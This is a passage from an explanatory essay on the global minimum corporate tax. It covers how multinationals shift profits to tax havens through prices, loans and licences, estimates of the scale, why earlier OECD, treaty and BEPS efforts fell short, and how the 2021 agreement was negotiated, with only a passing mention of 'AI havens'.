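# The global minimum corporate tax, tax havens and what they suggest for AI havens

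## How multinational companies move profits to tax havens

The global minimum corporate tax requires large multinational companies to pay at least 15 percent tax on their profits. More than 130 countries and territories agreed to it in 2021, after companies had spent decades booking a growing share of their profits in tax havens, jurisdictions that attract foreign companies' profits by taxing them little or not at all. The agreement also interests people considering how to deal with AI havens, jurisdictions that attract AI companies by having weaker rules than other states, because it lets other states tax profits that a haven leaves untaxed, whether or not the haven agrees.

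### Separate companies with the same owners

A multinational company is legally a group of companies. A parent owns subsidiaries, and each subsidiary is a legal person with its own accounts. Countries generally tax each subsidiary on its own profit instead of treating the whole group as a single taxpayer. For example, France taxes the French subsidiary's profit, and the Netherlands taxes the Dutch subsidiary's. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich states that writes the common guidelines for taxing multinationals, calls this the separate entity approach.

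Shareholders in a multinational such as Starbucks care about its total profit and have no reason to mind whether a given sum appears in the books of the Dutch subsidiary or the French one, as the legal scholar Adam Kern points out in *The Hole in the Global Minimum Tax* (2025). But they do care how much tax the group pays, so a group that can choose which of its companies records the profit will favour the one in the state with the lower rate. Booking profit in a low-tax jurisdiction without moving the activity that earned it is called profit shifting.

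Companies in a multinational group constantly sell, lend and license things to each other, and the prices they set determine where the profit ends up. To stop them from using these prices to shift profits, tax authorities apply the arm's length principle, which the OECD explains in its *TPG2022 Preface* (2022). Each company must pay tax as if it had dealt with its sister companies on the terms independent businesses would have agreed. If a German factory sells engines to a Swiss sister company for €500 apiece while unrelated buyers pay €800, the German tax authority may calculate the factory's profit as though the price had been €800.

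### Prices, loans and licences

*The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022) distinguishes three ways multinationals shift profits to tax havens. The first is through the prices of ordinary goods and services. A subsidiary in a high-tax country sells cheaply to its sister company in a haven and buys from it at inflated prices. The second is through internal loans. The haven company lends money to the company in the high-tax country, sometimes at a high interest rate, and the interest payments move taxable profit to the haven. The third is through intellectual property. A group develops a patent, trademark or algorithm in a high-tax country, transfers it to a subsidiary in a haven, and has its other companies pay that subsidiary royalties.

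Suppose a group earns a profit of €100 million a year in a country with a 25 percent corporate tax. Without tax planning, it owes €25 million. It then transfers its trademark to a subsidiary in a haven that has no corporate tax, and its operating company pays that subsidiary a royalty of €80 million a year to use the name. The operating company deducts the royalty as a business cost, reports a profit of €20 million and owes €5 million. The haven subsidiary reports €80 million and owes nothing. The group still earns €100 million before tax, and its staff and customers stay where they were, but its tax rate drops from 25 percent to 5 percent.

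To recover the tax, an inspector has to show that an independent owner would have charged less than €80 million. If the inspector could establish €30 million as the proper royalty, taxable profit would rise to €70 million and the tax to €17.5 million. But no independent company has ever licensed this trademark, so there is no market price for comparison. The OECD's *Statement of the arm's length principle* (2022) concedes that the principle is difficult to apply to unique intangibles and specialised services. One remedy it offers is to divide the combined profit of the companies involved, but the inspector then has to argue about the division. *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*, by Gidron, Wier and Zucman, states that tax agencies lack the capacity to enforce the principle, and that for intangibles it often has no clear meaning.

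The best-known cases date from the first two decades of this century. Starbucks declared tax losses in Britain, where it had nearly a third of the market, while giving its investors a much more positive account. Apple's chief executive admitted to the US Congress that several of the company's subsidiaries had no tax residence anywhere. Google sent profits through a chain of European companies and paid almost no tax on billions of dollars. Kern cites research that puts two oil companies, Saudi Aramco and Exxon Mobil, among the five largest profit shifters in the world, although technology companies get most of the attention.

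Such arrangements cost much less than they save. *Balancing profit shifting and investment*, by Bilicka, Devereux and Güçeri, uses British corporate tax returns to estimate that setting up a structure costs about 1.5 percent of a company's true taxable profit and running it costs another 3 percent. At those rates, the group in the example would spend about €4.5 million to save €20 million. Once the structure exists, shifting an additional euro through it costs little, so many companies report no taxable profit in the high-tax country year after year.

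### How much profit moves

No company reports its shifted profit as such, and economists have to infer it. Tørsløv and colleagues start from the wages that companies pay. In most countries, foreign-owned companies earn slightly less profit per dollar of wages than local companies do. In tax havens they earn vastly more. Foreign companies in Ireland booked about $8 of profit for every dollar they paid Irish employees in 2015, while local Irish companies booked about 50 cents. The method treats the difference as shifted profit:

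shifted profit = wages paid by foreign companies × (their profit-to-wage ratio − the local companies' ratio)

So for each dollar of Irish wages, about $7.50 counts as profit shifted from elsewhere. Tørsløv and colleagues estimated that multinationals shifted $616 billion into 41 havens in 2015. The havens include Switzerland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands as well as the Caribbean islands. The total was 36 percent of all foreign profits, meaning the profits that companies book outside the country of their headquarters. American multinationals shifted more than half of their foreign profits, and others shifted about a quarter.

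The calculation depends on three assumptions that could be wrong: that having more machinery per worker does not by itself raise the ratio of profits to wages, that foreign and local companies in a haven face equally strong competition, and that the local companies are not taking in shifted profits of their own. The estimate is too high if foreign companies have more market power, and too low if local companies also take in shifted profits. Detailed American data provide a check. In 2015 the haven subsidiaries of US groups made $3.46 of profit per dollar of wages, compared with 46 cents for their other foreign subsidiaries, whereas in the 1960s and 1970s there was no gap. Differences in industry, capital and research spending explained little of it, and only 8 percent of the research staff in US groups' foreign subsidiaries worked in havens. A separate count of unusually large royalties,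 fees and interest payments flowing into havens came to $649 billion, close to the first figure.

In the newest update, Gidron and colleagues estimate that companies shifted $1,038 billion of profits in 2023, or 34 percent of foreign profits, up from 4 percent in 1975. Ireland received the most ($184 billion), followed by the Netherlands ($164 billion) and Singapore ($132 billion). Governments worldwide lost the equivalent of 7.6 percent of the corporate tax they collected. The loss was 7 percent in the United States and 23 percent in the United Kingdom. The figures before 2015 are rougher because Gidron and colleagues assume that shifting worldwide grew at the same pace as shifting by American multinationals.

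Other methods give smaller estimates. *Global Profit Shifting of Multinational Companies* uses large groups' country-by-country reports of their profits, staff and taxes. These companies booked 7 percent of their profits, but employed only 0.4 percent of their staff, in places with effective tax rates below 5 percent. Shifting profits saved them €53 billion, or 15 percent of their tax payments. Many older studies of individual companies found even weaker effects, with reported profits only a little over 1 percent lower for each additional percentage point in the tax rate. Bilicka and colleagues found that one reason is that those studies usually leave out companies that report no taxable profit, and so miss the ones that have shifted all their profits. The British data show a drop of 2.4 percent per point when such companies are included, compared with 1.3 percent when they are left out.

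The Tax Foundation, an American think tank that favours low taxes, rejected the approach of an early version of the Tørsløv study, arguing that it confuses ordinary tax competition among developed countries with evasion through rogue ones. This objection concerns how the profit shifting is labelled and doesn't change the sums. Michel makes a more substantial point in *Trends in Base Erosion and Profit Shifting*, citing an estimate that about 60 percent of the profits in havens come from real investment there. That is hard to reconcile with Ireland, where the excess over local companies' profitability makes up more than nine tenths of the profits foreign companies book. Still, the estimates differ so much that "hundreds of billions of dollars a year" is safer than any single figure.

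### Whether shifting has declined

In 2013 the OECD and the G20 group of large economies began a project against base erosion and profit shifting (BEPS). At the end of 2017 the United States cut its corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 percent and added measures against profit shifting. For some years neither seemed to make a difference. In *Global Profit Shifting, 1975-2019*, Wier and Zucman (2022) found that havens held 36 percent of foreign profits in 2015 and 37 percent in 2019, with no discernible decline.

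With four more years of data, Gidron and colleagues find that the share of foreign profits shifted to tax havens stayed near 36 percent until 2019, fell to 31 percent in 2020–2022 and rose to 34 percent in 2023. In dollars, profit shifting grew by 69 percent between 2015 and 2023, while total foreign profits grew by 80 percent. If the share had kept rising at its earlier rate of 0.7 percentage points a year, it would have passed 40 percent by 2023. Gidron and colleagues take the break in the trend as a sign that the countermeasures had some effect, but warn that it does not prove causation.

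American companies account for the entire decline. Their haven share fell from above 50 percent in 2018 to 41 percent in 2023, while that of all other groups rose from 27 to 31 percent. Since BEPS also applied to European and Asian groups, the American tax reform is a more likely cause than BEPS. But the evidence on American companies is not settled. Garcia-Bernardo, Janský and Zucman (2025), in *Did the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act Reduce Profit Shifting*, found that between 2017 and 2020 US companies reduced the share of profit they booked abroad by only 1 to 5 percentage points, and that about half of their foreign profit stayed in havens throughout. These findings are hard to reconcile with a global share that was already falling in 2020.

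The OECD's indicators are just as mixed. Accounting Times reported that median profit per employee in what the OECD calls investment hubs fell from $105,000 in 2017 to $85,000 in 2022, compared with $18,000 elsewhere. These hubs are places with foreign investment far out of proportion to their economies. In its *Corporate Tax Statistics 2026* (2026), the OECD notes that some signs of a mismatch between profits and activity have recently risen slightly again, and that high inflation in 2023 may have distorted the data. All these series end by 2023, a year before the first countries began to apply the minimum tax.

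### Competition for profits and competition for investment

States use low taxes to compete for booked profit and for real investment, such as factories, laboratories and data centres. A haven can attract booked profit with little more than a low tax rate and a company register. To attract real investment, a state has to persuade a company to build there, and the company will weigh wages, infrastructure and courts as well as tax. If only the profit moves, the other country loses tax revenue but keeps the jobs, which it would also lose if the factory moved.

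Competing for foreign profit especially suits small states. A small state whose own companies earn €1 billion collects €250 million at a tax rate of 25 percent. If it cuts the rate to 5 percent and attracts €20 billion of foreign profit, it collects €1.05 billion. A large economy would lose far more tax on its existing companies than it could gain from foreign profit. Tørsløv and colleagues find that havens collect more corporate tax, relative to national income, than countries with higher rates.

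Large states can also end up competing for investment. Kern describes this competition as a game between two countries, simplified here with round numbers. A company with €100 million of profit splits its business evenly between the countries if their tax rates are equal, and otherwise moves all of it to the one with the lower rate. When both rates are 30 percent, each country collects €15 million. If one cuts its rate to 20 percent, it collects €20 million and the other collects nothing. The other then makes the same cut, and each collects €10 million with the same investment as before the cuts.

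Statutory rates, the headline rates written into law, have fallen as this reasoning predicts. The Tax Foundation calculates that the worldwide average fell from 40.18 percent in 1980 to 23.58 percent in 2025. Kern cites a study by Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano in which countries with fewer restrictions on outbound investment cut their rates further than countries with more restrictions. A general change in political preferences would not explain that difference. The decline has recently stopped. The OECD reports in *Corporate tax revenues remain elevated while tax rates stabilise* (2026) that the average in the Inclusive Framework, the body of about 147 jurisdictions that negotiates these tax rules at the OECD, fell from 28.0 percent in 2000 to 21.5 percent in 2019 and has since stayed around 21.2 percent.

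People have long disagreed about whether the fall in tax rates did any harm. ICLE's *The Tax Cartel*, a brief from an American think tank that wants governments to abandon the minimum tax, sets out the main arguments for tax competition. One comes from the economist Charles Tiebout, who argued in 1956 that governments provide better services at a lower price when residents and businesses can leave. Another is that corporate taxes reduce wages. In a study of more than 55,000 companies in nine European countries, each extra dollar of corporate tax eventually lowered the wage bill by about 75 cents, and German municipal data gave a figure of 51 cents per euro. ICLE also observes that corporate tax revenue in OECD countries held steady at about 2.5 to 3.5 percent of GDP while rates halved, and concludes that there was no race to the bottom.

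The steady revenue is weaker evidence than it looks because it came from a much larger base. Gidron and colleagues show that corporate profits grew from 14 to 20 percent of global income between 1975 and 2023. They put the tax that companies worldwide actually paid at 20 percent of profits in 2023, down from an estimated 27 percent in 1967. Lower taxes may have helped profits grow, but governments collected a smaller share of them.

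According to Kern, most economists who work on the subject think tax competition leaves taxes and public spending too low. A state that cuts its rate takes capital from its neighbours and has no reason to consider their loss, so states cut further than they would if they decided together. The opposing school, which follows Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan, argues that governments tax capital too heavily when they don't have to compete, and that competition corrects this. Tiebout's argument doesn't fit profit shifting well, because it assumes that people who stop paying for a government's services also give them up. The company in the royalty example still uses the roads, courts and schools of the country whose tax it avoids. Kern mentions that Peter Dietsch and Thomas Rixen compare this to getting into an expensive gym with a membership card from a cheap one.

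One argument for tax havens is that they protect investment in high-tax countries, because a company that can shift its profits has less reason to move its factory. Bilicka and colleagues estimate that when the tax rate rises by one percentage point, companies that shift profits cut their investment by 0.8 percent and other companies cut theirs by 1.8 percent. Kern suspects that states will compete harder for real investment once shifting profits becomes difficult. But companies also spend money on avoiding tax, and that spending produces nothing. In Bilicka and colleagues' model of these effects, a minimum tax of 15 percent leaves the world better off, but a much higher one does not, because the lost investment outweighs the savings from reduced avoidance. The best minimum rate in the model is 18 percent for a country that taxes its own companies at 30 percent, and 13 percent for one that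 taxes them at 20 percent.

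## Why earlier agreements did not stop profit shifting

Limiting tax competition may benefit the world as a whole, but a haven can lose a lot from it. For about two decades before the minimum tax, governments mostly pursued agreements that needed the havens' consent and offered them little in return.

### What a haven gives up

If all countries agreed on a rate of 25 percent, the small state in the earlier example would lose its €20 billion of foreign profit, and its revenue would fall from €1.05 billion to €250 million. A large country whose own companies earn €1,000 billion has the opposite interest. At 25 percent it collects €250 billion. If it cut its rate to 5 percent and attracted the same €20 billion of foreign profit, it would collect only €51 billion.

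If the shifted profit returned to the large countries, they would collect €5 billion in tax on it and the haven would lose €800 million. They could compensate the haven in full and still gain €4.2 billion. But a treaty binds only the states that sign it, and a haven has no reason to sign without compensation.

A small state may find a minimum rate easier to accept than a single common rate. *Jeux Sans Frontieres* (Kanbur and Keen, 1993) models two countries of different size. The smaller country loses from any common rate between the rates the two would choose on their own, but both gain from a minimum rate in that range. The larger country can respond to the minimum by raising its own rate, which keeps the smaller country attractive.

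With several havens, the small state's gain depends on what the others do. Suppose the haven in the example raises its rate to 15 percent under an agreement. Its revenue rises to €3.15 billion if the €20 billion of foreign profit stays, but falls to €150 million if a rival haven remains outside the agreement at 5 percent and takes that profit. The rival collects an extra €1 billion, and it can collect more by raising its own rate, because the next lowest rate available to companies is now 15 percent.

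Elsayyad and Konrad's *Fighting Multiple Tax Havens* (2010) models this effect for bank secrecy. A large country tries to close two havens by paying them to stop hiding its residents' savings. Suppose the residents could hide €40 million of income, and the tax rate at home is 25 percent. Each haven has loyal clients with €10 million, who prefer it for its language or location, and the remaining €20 million goes to whichever haven charges the lower fee. While both are open, competition for these mobile clients holds fees down, and each haven can expect to earn €2.5 million. If one closes, the other can charge the full 25 percent on €30 million and earn €7.5 million.

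The large country can therefore close both havens for €5 million if it makes a single offer that takes effect only when both accept. If it deals with them one after the other, the first costs €2.5 million and the second €7.5 million, for a total of €10 million. That equals what the country would gain in tax, and its residents would also be paying more than they used to pay in fees. So in the model the large country never benefits from dealing with the havens in sequence. Closing only one haven leaves it worse off than closing neither.

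Elsayyad and Konrad assume payments rather than threats mainly to keep the model simple, and they note that carrying out a threat would also harm the large country. In later work on tax negotiations, Konrad found that worldwide coordination is least likely when states negotiate in sequence and leave the most unpredictable country until last.

### The OECD's campaign against harmful tax competition

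In 1996 ministers from the OECD countries asked the organisation for measures against "harmful tax competition". In response, the OECD's *Harmful Tax Competition* (1998) set out four signs of a tax haven: little or no tax on the relevant income, no effective exchange of information with other tax authorities, a lack of transparency, and no requirement that companies carry out substantial activities there. It covered business that is easy to move between countries, such as finance and the licensing of intangibles, and left out tax incentives for factories and equipment.

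The OECD's report recognized that a state able to finance itself without an income tax has no interest in stopping a race to the bottom and is unlikely to cooperate. It also warned that business could move to jurisdictions outside any agreement. But it expressly denied that there was a general minimum rate below which a country would be competing harmfully. The campaign therefore asked havens to give up business while ruling out a minimum rate, which would leave a small state better off in Kanbur and Keen's model. Luxembourg and Switzerland abstained from the vote on the report.

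The OECD then examined 47 possible havens. It cleared six. It left another six, including Bermuda and the Cayman Islands, off its list of havens because they had promised in advance to change their practices. *Towards Global Tax Co-operation* (2000) named the remaining 35. They had until 31 July 2001 to make the same promise and until the end of 2005 to carry it out. The OECD would put any that refused on a second list, of uncooperative havens, against which member states could take joint "defensive measures".

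Some of these measures would have worked without a haven's consent. Members could have barred companies from deducting payments to a listed haven, or taxed such payments as they left the country. In the earlier example, the operating company saves €20 million by deducting an €80 million royalty. Without the deduction it would save nothing, whatever the tax rate in the haven. But the OECD let each member decide whether to act, and the members never imposed the measures as a group.

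The OECD was also more lenient with its own members. It found 47 potentially harmful tax regimes among them, including Ireland's financial services centre, Dutch tax rulings and American foreign sales corporations. But members had first reviewed their own regimes, and no member appeared on the list of havens.

The United States at first supported the campaign. In the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Welcomes OECD Report on Harmful Tax Competition Havens*, Lawrence Summers, Treasury Secretary under President Clinton, called the identification of havens a crucial step. In May 2001 his successor under President Bush, Paul O'Neill, turned against the campaign. The Royal Gazette, a Bermudian newspaper, quoted O'Neill as being troubled by the premise that "low tax rates are somehow suspect" and as calling the OECD's work too broad. He wanted a narrower system for sharing the specific information needed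 to prosecute illegal activity. According to The Irish Times' *US pulls out of OECD tax controls*, the European Commission regretted the U.S. decision and feared it would also delay a European agreement on savings accounts.

The OECD narrowed the project that autumn. It stopped asking for a commitment on substantial activities, so a jurisdiction could stay off the list of uncooperative havens by promising only transparency and the exchange of information. Eleven jurisdictions had made commitments by the time of the progress report, and the OECD (2001) noted that several of them had no direct taxes and did not need to introduce any. Luxembourg, which had abstained in 1998, remarked that the new report was even further from the goal of combating harmful competition over where companies locate.

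Even the narrower promises produced little for years. Elsayyad and Konrad count only 100 information exchange agreements between OECD countries and financial centres from 2000 to April 2009, and cite a study by Robert Kudrle that found no significant effect of the campaign on foreign portfolio investment in havens. The retreat mattered even more for companies, because information exchange helps a tax authority discover income that a taxpayer has concealed. The company in the royalty example openly reports the royalty in its tax return, and the inspector's difficulty is proving that the price is wrong.

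### Where the bank deposits went after 2009

The financial crisis revived the effort against hidden accounts. In April 2009 the G20 threatened to sanction any haven that did not sign at least 12 treaties on exchanging bank information. Within five days every haven had agreed, and the G20 declared the era of bank secrecy over. *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) tested that claim. It covers individuals' savings, not company profits, but it is a rare direct measurement of what happens when some havens join an agreement and others stay out.

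The treaties were weak because they provided for information only on request, so a tax authority had to name a taxpayer and show grounds for suspicion. The United States made 894 requests under more than 80 treaties between 2006 and 2010, while a single Swiss bank admitted to having over 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. Havens also filled their treaty quotas partly by signing with each other, and almost a third of the treaties they signed in 2009 were with other havens.

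For the study, the Bank for International Settlements supplied confidential quarterly figures on the deposits that residents of each country held in 13 havens, from the end of 2003 to the middle of 2011. Those havens held about three quarters of the deposits in all the havens that report to the bank. Johannesen and Zucman compared pairs of countries that had signed a treaty, such as France and Switzerland, with pairs that had not. In simplified form, they estimated the equation

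log(deposits) = β × treaty + pair effect + quarter effect + error

where "treaty" equals 1 once a pair has an agreement and 0 before. The pair effect absorbs lasting differences, such as distance or a common language, and the quarter effect absorbs shocks common to all pairs, such as the financial crisis. What remains in β is the change in deposits that goes with a treaty. The estimate was −0.116, a drop of about 11 percent. Since tax evaders probably owned only about half of the deposits, their own response may have been twice as large.

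Most of the money appears to have gone to other havens. Each additional treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits by 1.2 percent in every haven it had no treaty with, but had no such effect where it had a treaty. The increase was 1.8 percent in havens that also stayed out of a European scheme for taxing interest, such as Hong Kong and Singapore. Between 2007 and 2011, deposits grew by 60 percent in Cyprus, which signed two treaties that met the OECD's standard, and fell by 15 percent in Guernsey, which signed 19. Total deposits in havens stayed at about $2.7 trillion.

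After France and Switzerland agreed to exchange information, the adviser to one of France's richest people thought it too risky to leave the client's $160 million in undeclared Swiss accounts or to bring it home. The adviser suggested moving it to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had promised France any information. The money returned to France only after recordings of this advice became public.

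Johannesen and Zucman checked whether havens had simply signed treaties with countries whose deposits were already declining, and found no sign that they had. Deposits between banks, which have nothing to do with personal tax evasion, did not respond to the treaties, so a general decline in the more cooperative havens is unlikely to explain the result.

The main estimate may leave out some of the treaties' effect. Many clients hold accounts through shell companies in places such as Panama, and their deposits are recorded as Panamanian. These deposits may have reacted much more strongly to the treaties. Other clients may have left their money where it was and begun to declare it. In Switzerland, however, EU residents voluntarily declared only about 10 to 20 percent of their interest income, and the share rose no faster for residents of countries with new treaties than for residents of countries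 without them. Comparable data for other havens do not exist.

A haven could meet the threshold of 12 treaties and still have none with most countries. It could go on serving clients from those countries, and could take in money leaving havens that had signed more treaties. A complete network between the 52 havens in the study and all other countries would have needed about 11,000 treaties. Johannesen and Zucman concluded that a single agreement covering all havens would work better, which the model by Elsayyad and Konrad also implies.

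### Access to the American market

The United States used a financial penalty to get foreign banks to share account information. The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which Congress passed in 2010, requires these banks to identify their American clients and report those clients' accounts every year. A bank that refuses loses 30 percent of certain payments from the United States, such as dividends and interest. If a bank in a haven received $100 million of such payments a year for clients from many countries, refusing would cost it $30 million a year, probably far more than it could earn by hiding a few American accounts.

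Each haven that signed the G20's treaties increased the business available to the others. Under FATCA, a neighbouring haven cannot easily take over the secret accounts, because its banks face the same charge. A bank needs access to American investments regardless of what other havens do, and havens changed their secrecy laws so that their banks could comply.

The OECD completed the Common Reporting Standard in 2014 to give other countries a similar flow of information. Banks report the accounts of foreign residents to their own government, which automatically passes the data to the clients' home countries each year. More than 100 jurisdictions now take part. The standard has no withholding tax of its own, but it built on FATCA, for which banks had already set up systems to find American clients. Havens that supplied information to the United States also had a weaker case for refusing it to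 France or Germany.

The United States has never joined the standard, and under FATCA it sends other countries less information than it receives. *Triumph in Taxing Times?* (Young 2023), a conference draft on the politics of these negotiations, cites the political scientist Lukas Hakelberg's argument that American domestic politics essentially decides whether international tax rules become stricter. The collapse of the OECD's first campaign in 2001 and the success of FATCA both fit that argument. A small country could not have imposed FATCA, because foreign banks could have left its market.

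### The BEPS project

Automatic reporting made it harder for individuals to hide money but did not stop companies from legally shifting profits. Profit shifting became a political issue after the financial crisis, when governments were cutting spending and newspapers were reporting how little tax Starbucks, Google and Apple paid. In 2015, two years into the BEPS project, the OECD and the G20 published a package of 15 actions.

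Several actions dealt with particular techniques, such as excessive interest payments or financial instruments that two countries classify differently. Others revised the rules on internal prices, so that profit from a patent or trademark should go to the companies whose staff develop it and control its risks. One produced a multilateral convention through which governments could amend many of their bilateral tax treaties at once. Most of the package consisted of recommendations. Only four parts became minimum standards that participating states had to meet:

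| Minimum standard | What a state must do |
|---|---|
| Harmful tax practices | Reserve special low-tax regimes for companies with real activity, and tell other tax authorities about certain private tax rulings |
| Treaty abuse | Deny treaty benefits to companies set up mainly to obtain them |
| Country-by-country reports | Make large groups report where they earn profit, pay tax and employ people |
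| Dispute resolution | Settle disagreements with other states over which of them may tax a profit |

For patents, the rule on real activity lets a state offer a special low rate only on a share of the income, based on how much of the research costs the company paid itself. If a subsidiary spent €30 million of the €100 million that went into a patent and bought the rest of the research from its sister companies, the low rate applies to about 30 percent of the income, or slightly more because the rule allows a limited uplift. This stops a group from developing a patent elsewhere and moving all the income into a special regime.

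A state that taxes all companies at zero has no special regime to restrict, so in 2018 the participating states extended the activity requirement to jurisdictions with little or no corporate tax. Bermuda, the Cayman Islands and others passed laws requiring certain companies to have adequate staff, spending and premises, but none of these jurisdictions had to raise its tax rate.

The group with the trademark can still shift profit under the new rules. If its haven subsidiary is an empty shell, an inspector in the high-tax country has a strong case for taxing most of the €80 million royalty. But the group can move a dozen managers to the haven to run the brand. If they cost €3 million a year, that is still far less than the €20 million the group saves in tax. The inspector can dispute the size of the royalty, but the subsidiary now has people doing real work, and the haven may still charge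 no tax. In such cases the activity requirement can lead the group to move jobs out of the high-tax country along with the profit.

### Country-by-country reports

Before BEPS, a tax authority often knew only about the part of a multinational in its own country. A group with annual revenue of at least €750 million must now report its revenue, profit, tax, employees and tangible assets for each jurisdiction where it operates. The parent company usually files the report with its own tax authority, which sends it to the authorities in the other jurisdictions. An inspector can then see, for example, that a group earned €80 million in a jurisdiction where it has no staff.

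The inspector may use such a mismatch to select a company for audit, but may not calculate a new tax bill from the report alone. A new bill still requires analyzing individual transactions under the arm's length principle. The reporting requirement did not make profit shifting illegal. The reports are confidential, but governments publish aggregate figures that economists use to estimate profit shifting.

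### What BEPS left to each state

BEPS did include rules that need no cooperation from havens, under which a country taxes its own multinationals on the profits of their foreign subsidiaries. *Back to the Future* (Dean, Ryu and Lopez-Flores, 2025) traces the American version, Subpart F, to President Kennedy, who complained in 1961 about companies using internal prices and patent licences to avoid tax. Subpart F lets the United States tax certain income of a foreign subsidiary before the subsidiary pays it out to the parent. The OECD recommended such rules in 1998 and again in 2015, but did not make them compulsory either time. A country that adopts strict rules alone puts its own multinationals at a disadvantage against those based elsewhere, so large countries also had a reason to avoid them.

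According to Young, Hakelberg's research suggests that the Obama administration weakened the measures against profit shifting because it had failed to pass a tax reform at home and did not want to harm American companies or American tax revenue. The package made no recommendation about taxing profits in the digital economy, the subject of its first action. In Europe, the consent problem arose within the EU, where tax laws need unanimity. Ireland, Luxembourg and, until recently, the Netherlands resisted common corporate tax rules that larger members wanted.

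The OECD still needed non-members to apply the four minimum standards, since companies could otherwise shift profit through countries that ignored them. In 2016 it created the Inclusive Framework, in which havens and developing countries formally take part on an equal footing with OECD members. Members of the framework commit to the standards and to peer review, in which they examine one another's laws and publish the results. A haven could join without raising its tax rate, which helps explain why so many did. Dean and colleagues call the OECD's recent efforts at inclusion half-hearted and argue that it still favours its rich members. Even so, the havens already belonged to the Inclusive Framework when it began negotiating a minimum rate a few years later.

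There is little evidence that BEPS reduced profit shifting, since only American companies shifted less after 2019. Other companies might have shifted more without BEPS, but nobody has been able to separate the effect of its 15 actions from everything else that changed in those years.

Governments have kept the BEPS rules alongside the minimum tax. In June 2026, the OECD official Pierce O'Reilly said it was too early to tell whether the new tax made any of those rules unnecessary, and described the view among countries as "let's wait and see" (Bloomberg Tax, *OECD Says Earlier Profit-Shifting Standards Should Stay for Now*, 2026).

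## How the 2021 agreement was reached

The Inclusive Framework could agree on a minimum rate only after the interests of the large economies changed. Between 2017 and 2021, the United States began taxing its companies' profits in tax havens every year, other countries began taxing American technology companies on their sales, and the pandemic left most governments short of money.

### The American minimum tax of 2017

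Until 2017 the United States taxed its multinationals on their worldwide profits, but a company could usually postpone the tax for as long as its foreign subsidiaries kept the money. When the company brought the profit back to the United States, it subtracted the foreign tax it had paid from its American bill. Young points out that this gave the American government a reason to tolerate profit shifting out of other countries. If American companies paid less tax to France or Germany, the government could hope to collect more itself.

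The 2017 tax reform removed most of that incentive. It largely exempted dividends from foreign subsidiaries and put a yearly minimum tax on the subsidiaries' profits. The tax is known as GILTI, after its target, "global intangible low-taxed income". A company that paid no foreign tax owed 10.5 percent, half the new American rate, on foreign profit above a 10 percent return on its foreign factories and equipment. If its haven subsidiary earned $80 million a year and owned no such assets, the company now owed $8.4 million on that profit.

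GILTI let companies average their taxes across countries, which weakened it. Suppose a group earned $100 million in Germany, taxed at 25 percent, and $100 million in a haven, taxed at zero. It would owe 10.5 percent of the total, or $21 million, but could subtract 80 percent of its German tax, or $20 million, and pay $1 million. If the haven profit had been taxed separately, the group would have owed $10.5 million on it.

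In 2018 Germany and France proposed an international version, under which a parent company's home country could tax a subsidiary's profit if the host country taxed it below an agreed rate. The Trump administration had little reason to object, since other countries' multinationals would take on a burden that American ones already carried. Low-tax European states such as Ireland had become less useful to American multinationals whether or not those states joined an agreement.

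### Digital services taxes and tariffs

Tax treaties generally let a country tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a physical presence there. A social network can sell advertising in France from an office in Dublin and owe France no tax on the profit. France responded with a digital services tax, which from January 2019 applied at 3 percent to large groups' French revenue from online advertising, user data and platforms. A company with €1 billion of such revenue owes €30 million wherever it books the profit, and even if it makes a loss. At a 20 percent profit margin, that equals 15 percent of its profit, on top of any tax in Ireland.

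Low-tax members had blocked an EU-wide version in 2018, so other European countries acted alone too. By mid-2020 Austria, Italy, Turkey, Britain and India had similar taxes, at rates between 2 and 7.5 percent. Mason (2021), in *The Fine Print on the Global Tax Deal*, counts about three dozen countries with new digital taxes. Amazon, Google and Facebook faced several different taxes on the same business, and told American trade officials that they preferred a common solution at the OECD.

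The Trump administration joined the talks while threatening tariffs. France agreed in early 2020 to postpone collecting its tax until the end of the year. That July the United States announced a 25 percent tariff on selected French goods, but suspended it for 180 days. The OECD estimated that such tax and trade disputes could cost more than 1 percent of world GDP, according to The News International's *If it joins 136 countries’ tax deal*.

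The negotiations had two parts, called pillars. Pillar One would give countries a right to tax large companies that sell to their residents, and Pillar Two was the minimum tax. Governments insisted on agreeing to both together. In December 2019 Steven Mnuchin, the US Treasury Secretary, demanded that each company be free to decide whether Pillar One applied to it, which the Europeans rejected. The United States left the Pillar One talks in June 2020, both pillars stalled, and governments missed their deadline at the end of that year.

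By 2021 governments had borrowed heavily to get through the pandemic, while technology companies had prospered. In *The EU and US Transatlantic Agendas on Taxation*, Kendrick links the breakthrough to the need for revenue. That need made a deal more attractive but can't have been enough, because governments were also short of money after the financial crisis and did not agree on a minimum rate then.

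### From 21 percent to 15

President Biden took office in January 2021 with plans to raise the American corporate tax rate from 21 to 28 percent and the GILTI rate to 21 percent. A global minimum would limit how far other countries could undercut these rates. Hodge (2021), in *Janet Yellen's corporate minimum tax plan won't work*, took the proposal for a global minimum as an admission that raising the domestic rate would make the United States less competitive.

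In February the new Treasury Secretary, Janet Yellen, dropped Mnuchin's demand. In April the administration proposed limiting Pillar One to no more than 100 of the largest and most profitable companies, in any industry. American technology companies would still pay, but so would European and Asian companies in other sectors.

Other governments took the planned GILTI rate of 21 percent as the American opening position for the global minimum. France, Germany and Italy welcomed it, and Ireland opposed it. Hungarian Conservative's *Global Minimum Tax*, a commentary critical of the plan, notes that a 21 percent floor would have meant higher taxes in most EU countries. The United States could have pressured Ireland by taxing American companies' Irish profits at 21 percent even without an agreement, but Biden's tax plans soon ran into trouble in the Senate. In May his administration settled for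 "at least" 15 percent.

The G7, a group of seven large, rich economies, endorsed that wording in June. The wider group took more persuading. According to the Wilson Center, negotiators excluded mining, oil, gas, regulated finance and shipping, and exempted some of the return on factories and machinery. *The OECD/G20 July Statement* (Saint-Amans, 2021) reported that 132 of the Inclusive Framework's 139 members had joined by early August.

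The compromise cost a lot of potential revenue. In *A new global minimum tax and the future of corporate taxation*, Zucman estimated that the agreed minimum would raise $150 billion a year for the United States, the EU and the main developing countries, compared with $575 billion from a 25 percent minimum without exclusions. But the United States could not win agreement to even 21 percent, so the larger sum was probably never achievable.

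### What Ireland, Estonia and Hungary obtained

Ireland, Estonia and Hungary were among the countries that refused to join in July. Other countries could tax companies on profits booked in these three without their consent. But any of the three could block an EU directive, because EU tax laws need unanimity, and the larger EU members wanted the whole EU to introduce the tax together.

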